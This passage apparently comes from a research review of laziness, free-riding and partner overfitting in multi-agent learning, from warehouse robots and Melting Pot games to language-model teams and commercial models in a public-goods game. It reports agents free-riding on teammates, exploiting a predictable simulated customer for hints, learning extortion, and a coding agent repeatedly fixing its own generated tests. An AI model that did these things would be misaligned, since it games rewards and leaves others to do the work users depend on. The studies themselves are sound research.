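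Deliveries by the independent PPO teams fell quickly as the number of robots grew. With ten robots, SRPO teams delivered more than independent PPO teams, both when all the robots used the same policy and when the team mixed two. With four robots, SRPO did no worse than independent PPO. The shared-policy tests are particularly useful because they change the number of players without introducing partners with unfamiliar policies.

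The paper attributes the drop to collisions, which are a different problem from laziness. Suppose a robot makes 10 deliveries an hour alone, and one fewer for each robot working alongside it. Four robots then make 28 deliveries an hour in total, while ten make only 10, even though every robot is working all the time. If the six extra robots instead park in an unused corner, the team still makes 28 deliveries, but the average per robot falls from 7 to 2.8.

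A falling average could come from crowding or from idle robots, but a falling total means that the added robots interfere with the others or change what they do. For example, a robot might hold back from a shelf whenever it sees another robot nearby, which is nearly always the case with ten robots. The total could then fall because of idleness, even without collisions.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to count how often a robot tries to move but is blocked, and how often it stands still despite having a clear path and work to do. They could also put the same ten robots in a larger warehouse, which should reduce crowding but would not stop robots from leaving the work to others.

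The warehouse experiment is direct evidence that a policy trained in a team of four can fail in a bigger one. It is only weak evidence about laziness, because it measures deliveries and not what each robot did. SRPO's success doesn't establish the cause of the failure either, because a robot that has practised with an unhelpful teammate may have learned to do more of the work itself, or just to steer around robots in its way.

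### What theory says about a new teammate

Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, calculated how much a team's prospects can change when someone joins or leaves. They describe each agent by a list of capabilities, such as speed and accuracy, and give each agent a share of influence over the team's rewards and over what happens next. These shares add up to 1. If V is the best average reward the old team could achieve and V⁺ is the best for the new team, then

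|V⁺ − V| ≤ K × a × (largest difference between the newcomer's capabilities and the old team's average),

where a is the newcomer's share of influence. The old team's average is weighted by influence, and K is a constant that depends on the game. A newcomer who exactly matches the old team's average leaves the best possible result unchanged.

The bound is usually too loose to be practical. Suppose a team averages 0.5 on each of two capabilities, and a fifth member joins with values of 0.9 and 0.1 and a one-fifth share of influence. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting that makes agents value later rewards almost as much as immediate ones, the bound allows a change at least eight times the best reward the team could reach.

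The bound also concerns what a team could achieve with the best possible policy. Two robots with the same motors and sensors have the same capabilities, even if one has learned to do nothing. Because the shares of influence always add up to 1, a new agent reduces everyone else's influence, whereas a new robot in a warehouse can share the work but also takes up space. Mahajan and colleagues derive a related bound for a team that keeps its old policy, but it has the same limitations.

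### Filling some of the seats

Melting Pot, a set of test games from DeepMind, varies how many of the players are unfamiliar. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* describes the original version, which has games for 2 to 16 players. Researchers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like. In the test, the map and rules stay the same, but some of the players are bots that the agents did not encounter in training. The main score averages only the trained agents' rewards.

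A test is in "resident" mode when the trained agents outnumber the bots, and in "visitor" mode when the bots outnumber the trained agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios.

One of the games has sixteen players and berries of three colours. Berries of each colour ripen faster when there are more of them, so everyone gains if the group plants mostly one colour. Players earn points for eating berries but not for planting them, which tempts them to leave the planting to others. In one scenario, four trained agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that mostly plant green. In another, fourteen trained agents share the field with two bots.

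An agent that never plants could do well in the first scenario, since twelve other players are planting. In the second, fourteen such agents would have few ripe berries to eat. Visitor mode can therefore hide free-riding that resident mode exposes, much as needing more workers exposes it in the table. The bots also behave differently in the two scenarios, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of numbers. Both scenarios have sixteen players, so they test the mix of players rather than the size of the team.

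Melting Pot has a third mode, universalization, in which copies of a single agent take every seat. This is a good test for free-riding, because an agent that always rests has nobody left to rely on. But it won't detect private conventions, because a robot that always steps left in the corridor, for example, gets past its own copies every time.

Copies of an agent can also fail together because the agent is a specialist. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, agents trained with the OPRE algorithm did well together and in other tests, but badly with copies of themselves. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, some of them had learned roles that relied on others to do the rest. The scoring deliberately penalises fixed roles by drawing the trained agents independently. A team may therefore have two of one specialist and none of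 another, so agents do best if they can take up whichever role is missing.

### Sharing rewards and staying out of the way

The same paper compared agents that learned from their own rewards with agents that learned from the group's average. In a game where players pick berries but somebody has to clean the river, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random play, because players with individual rewards had no reason to clean. But in most other games, sharing rewards made agents do worse. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of working out which agent earned what, and to the lazy agents that Sunehag and colleagues described.

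Shared rewards can thus remove the incentive to free-ride but still leave some agents without a useful learning signal. Low scores alone don't show that agents became lazy, though. According to the paper, agents may have become lazy in the cooking games, but no agent there learned to do better than random play, with or without shared rewards.

Agapiou and colleagues found that in one cooking scenario, an agent that pressed buttons at random scored higher than every trained agent. It did better because the bots were competent cooks and it mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents kept obstructing them. If the bots had needed help, an agent that stayed out of the way would presumably have scored much lower.

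## Language-model agents that learn or work together

Researchers have found both laziness and partner overfitting in language-model agents, mostly by training models much smaller than those in everyday use. In this setting, a model acts by writing a message, and its partner reads everything written so far before replying. The partner may be a second model with a different job, an opponent in a game, or a program that simulates a customer.

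### A planner that does all the work

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* found lazy agents in ReMA, a method that trains two agents to solve mathematics problems together. A planning agent breaks the problem down and decides what to do next, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both run on the same network, with different instructions for each role. The agents receive a reward only for the final answer, and every turn in the conversation gets equal credit for it.

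In one problem, the agents must find how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged. The planner accounts for the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculates 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent writes nothing. The planner then declares the problem finished, and the reasoning agent gives 2,520 as the answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260, which the pair might have found if the reasoning agent had counted the letters itself.

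To measure each agent's influence, the researchers stop the network from attending to one message and record how much its predictions for the next message change. Before training, both agents had considerable influence. After ReMA training, the reasoning agent had much less than the planner, and MATH500 accuracy had fallen from 75.0% to 74.4%. The researchers then told the reasoning agent never to leave a reply empty and the planner not to work out the final answer. Accuracy rose to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

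Weight sharing helped in the one-corridor Fetch task, but it didn't prevent laziness here. The reasoning agent has the same skills as the planner, so its laziness isn't due to weaker ability.

### A bias towards short conversations

The paper traces the problem to the training loss. ReMA uses a version of GRPO, a method that samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a conversation with T turns, turn t changes the network by

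gₜ = Zₜ / T,

where Zₜ is the change that turn would otherwise cause. The division is there to stop long conversations from dominating the training.

Suppose two conversations begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. If Zₜ is the same for both, each turn of the short conversation gets three times as much reinforcement. The paper's theorem shows that, in general, the short conversation has the larger effect unless Zₜ is larger for the long one by at least the ratio of their lengths. Empty or copied replies tend to occur in short conversations, as the researchers confirmed for the first 20 training steps, so reinforcing short conversations also reinforces laziness.

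This holds when the answers are right. The paper says training also favours the short conversation when both answers are wrong, because the penalty is smaller, but the formula implies the opposite. Dividing by two instead of six also triples the penalty, so failures make the network less likely to produce short conversations. The theorem doesn't determine the overall effect, which depends on how often the attempts succeed.

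### Rewards for influence and for starting again

The researchers' own method, Dr. MAMR, drops the division by T. They found that this change reduced laziness but did not eliminate it, so they added two rewards.

One is for influence. The program compares how probable the next message is with and without an earlier message in view:

influence = log p(next message | full history) − log p(next message | history without this message).

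If removing a message cuts the probability of the next one from 0.5 to 0.1, its influence is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.6. An empty message scores about 0. The paper's printed formula reverses the subtraction, presumably by mistake, which would give the most influential messages the lowest scores. Because a single conversation gives a noisy estimate, the program averages the scores of messages with nearly the same meaning from different attempts. As with influence rewards for game-playing agents, a misleading message can score as highly as a helpful one.

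The other reward is for useful restarts. Longer conversations give the reasoning agent more chances to be misled by its own mistakes, so Dr. MAMR lets it discard its work and start again from the planner's instructions. The program then hides the discarded work and checks how the probability of the final answer changes. The agent earns 1 if a right answer became more probable or a wrong one less probable, and loses 1 if the opposite happened.

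The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests, in per cent, for three sizes of Qwen2.5 model.

| Parameters | One trained agent | Two untrained agents | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.70 | 30.63 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7 billion | 55.08 | 50.24 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 58.05 | 55.41 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

ReMA improved on the untrained pair at every size but did worse than one agent trained alone. Dr. MAMR beat the single agent on average, though at 14 billion parameters the single agent was slightly ahead on two of the easier tests. Some of the larger gains come from only a few problems. On AIME24, a competition with 30 problems, the 14-billion-parameter pair solved eight and the single agent solved five.

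Putting the division by T back into Dr. MAMR lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 52.34% to 47.85%. Removing the influence reward lowered it to 45.31%, and removing the restart reward lowered it to 50.58%. These comparisons measure accuracy, not how lazy the agents became. ReMA's training was unstable, and the 7-billion-parameter model's reward collapsed to zero after 150 steps, so part of Dr. MAMR's lead over ReMA may come from steadier training.

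The study is evidence of laziness but not of partner overfitting, because the two agents always worked with each other. The researchers could test for overfitting by pairing the reasoning agent with a planner that gives good instructions but never does the calculations.

### Debating with an unfamiliar model

Qu and colleagues trained small Qwen models to debate school mathematics problems, using either independent PPO or SRPO, which trains each agent with an imagined partner somewhat worse than its real one. They then tested the models with new partners by pairing models of different sizes that had trained separately. They measured joint accuracy, which counts a problem as solved only if both models finish with the right answer.

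| Parameters of the two models | Independent PPO | SRPO | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 billion | 60.3% | 62.1% | 1.71 |
| 0.5 and 3 billion | 64.9% | 68.4% | 3.49 |
| 0.5 and 4 billion | 84.5% | 87.2% | 2.67 |
| 0.6 and 3 billion | 57.2% | 61.5% | 4.25 |
| 0.6 and 4 billion | 71.0% | 84.8% | 13.81 |
| 3 and 4 billion | 70.6% | 73.2% | 2.67 |

With SRPO, more of the debates that began with one right and one wrong answer ended with both models right, and fewer ended with both wrong. The researchers also paired each Qwen model with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that they hadn't trained. The Qwen models' own accuracy was 1.65 to 8.49 points higher with SRPO than with independent PPO.

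The results suggest that SRPO makes models better at debating with partners they hadn't trained with. They don't show that the other models had overfitted, because Qu and colleagues report no scores with the original training partners for comparison, and SRPO may have made the models better at debating with anyone. The error margins cover only repeated tests, not repeated training runs, and they call the experiment preliminary.

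The smallest model relied heavily on its partner under both methods. After independent PPO, it answered 37.9% of problems correctly when paired with the Llama model. When paired with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it must have answered at least 84.5% correctly, since that was the pair's joint accuracy. With SRPO, the figures were 40.5% and at least 87.2%. It evidently took many of its answers from the larger model. This is sensible with a better partner, and it raises joint accuracy, but the small model would do badly if the partner were confidently wrong.

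### Learning one customer's habits

A better test of partner overfitting comes from customer service. Companies can't easily get real customers for thousands of practice conversations, so developers have a language model play the customer. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. The agent had to carry out requests using tools that changed a database, and a program checked the database at the end.

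The researchers trained two versions of the agent. They set the simulated customer's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, to 0.1 for one version, making the customer very predictable, and to 1.0 for the other. They tested both agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with a customer played by GPT-4.1.

The agent with the predictable customer earned more reward in training and kept its high scores when tested with DeepSeek-V3.2. When tested with GPT-4.1, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent with the more varied customer earned less in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent. The researchers suspect that the first agent had learned phrasings that drew extra hints from its usual customer.

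The drop appeared only when the customer changed, which is good evidence of partner overfitting. However, the result comes from one model size and one pair of simulated customers. Raising the temperature varies a customer's wording more than its character, and the researchers recommend also using different models to play the customers, varying their personas, and adding interruptions.

*MIMESIS* (2026) also found that the choice of simulated user during training matters. Agents trained with the paper's own simulator instead of GPT-5.5 scored higher with all nine simulated users in the test, none of which they had encountered before. The average rose from 26.10 to 29.54. This doesn't establish that the earlier agents had overfitted to GPT-5.5, because the new simulator might simply provide better training.

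An agent can also cope with a very different partner. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), an agent that handles objects asked a user simulated by Gemini which object the user wanted. A real person's replies averaged 4.3 words, compared with Gemini's 30.2, but the agent succeeded on 27 of 50 tasks with the person and 29 with Gemini. The user mainly has to identify an object in this task, which probably gives the agent fewer of the user's habits to exploit than a long conversation about an order would.

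Fixed opponents raise the same concern. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on simple games against a fixed Gemini model. Qwen's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%. They interpret this as exploitation of the fixed opponent, but a model that was really improving would also win more. A broader set of tests gives better evidence, because progress on them levelled off with fixed opponents but continued with self-play.

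### Training with a mixed pool

If one predictable partner causes overfitting, a varied pool should help. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used such a pool to train small recurrent networks to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that the researchers, who were at Google, had trained language-model agents that cooperate, but the agents in the study were not language models.

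In each of 100 rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed player whose chance of cooperating depended only on the previous round, with the probabilities drawn at random. The learner wasn't told which kind it was facing.

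Learners trained this way came to cooperate with each other. Learners ended up defecting if they trained only with another learner, or if they trained with the mixed pool but were told who they were facing. Cooperation therefore depended both on a varied pool and on agents having to work out from their partner's behaviour how to respond.

Further experiments suggest why. Training with the random fixed players taught an agent to adapt to its opponent within a single game. The researchers froze this agent and trained a newcomer against it. The newcomer learned extortion, cooperating just enough to make it worthwhile for the other agent to keep cooperating. For example, a player who defects in a quarter of the rounds against a constant cooperator earns 1.25 per round, while the cooperator earns 0.5, still more than the zero from mutual defection. When two extortionate agents then trained together,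 each pushed the other towards cooperation, but with one of the two learning algorithms, some pairs later went back to defecting.

Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could apply the approach to language models by varying their co-players' instructions, fine-tuning or policies. This is plausible, since language models already adapt to what they read, but the experiments with small networks don't test it.

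### Holding back without having trained together

Language models can also leave the work to others when nobody has trained them as a team. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. The pool needs to reach 120 units, or 20 per player if they contribute equally. If it falls short, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with a known probability.

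Grok 4.20 was unusually generous and paid about 35 units per player in groups made up only of its own copies. Three of the other four models paid less as the researchers increased the number of Grok players from one to five. GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 10.5 units when all five of its partners were Grok, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also fell below an equal share. Qwen3-235B did not pay less as Grok players were added.

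This is free-riding, because these models kept more of their money while Grok paid most of the cost. It isn't partner overfitting, because the researchers did no training and the models adjusted during the game to what the others had paid. The same models paid about 20 units when playing with copies of themselves, whereas an overfitted agent keeps its old habits when its partner changes.

Some of this free-riding did no harm. Five players who each contribute 4 units per round fill the pool in six rounds without any help. Claude and Gemini contributed less mainly because they stopped once the pool was full, when further contributions would have been wasted. GPT-5.6 Luna also held back contributions before the pool was full.

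The models did not consistently adapt well, though. In 1,000 games with scripted partners, they made the best possible response only 186 times, all in games where that response was to pay exactly an equal share. When their partners never paid anything, which put the target out of reach, every model still contributed.

Mixed groups could also fail without overfitting. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Gemini typically contributes exactly its share, and Qwen usually contributes nothing in the last round, which leaves the pool just short of the target. Swapping partners would therefore cause a large loss here, even though these models had never trained together on the game.

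The study tested one game, in English, and ran it ten times per condition. The prompt's wording, that the group "must" reach the target, may have encouraged contributions. The models also had to add up the pool themselves, so some of the wasted payments could be arithmetic mistakes.

### Larger models and working teams

The training experiments in this section used models of at most 32 billion parameters on mathematics, simple games and service tasks. Developers now also train models to manage teams of agents, often with fixed partners. *E³-Orch* (2026), for instance, trains only the orchestrator, which plans and delegates. The agents that do the work stay frozen, so the orchestrator could learn habits that suit only them.

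According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its large model Kimi K2.5 with bonuses for how it organised its sub-agents. The company gradually reduced those bonuses to zero, leaving only the reward for the task's outcome. This removes the incentive to start pointless sub-agents, but agents that share a reward can still free-ride.

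Studies of coding teams have found failures that look like laziness but come from poor management. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a main agent that assigned 17 sub-agents to investigate how a program behaved and none to write it. The resulting program was incomplete and wouldn't build. In other cases, a sub-agent failed and the main agent neither retried the work nor reassigned it.

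Delegation can also stop an agent from neglecting part of a job. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, rebuilding a program alone, passed 706 of 949 tests after 10.5 hours but only 714 after 20, because it kept fixing test cases it had generated itself. In a separate run of 4.3 hours, a main agent divided the unfinished features among sub-agents, and the team passed 143 of the 235 tests that the single agent still failed. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often teams help.

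These coding studies don't test whether large models overfit to the partners they trained with. The closest evidence still comes from Chirra and colleagues, who found that when asked only for a high self-play score, stronger models wrote game-playing programs that overfitted more.
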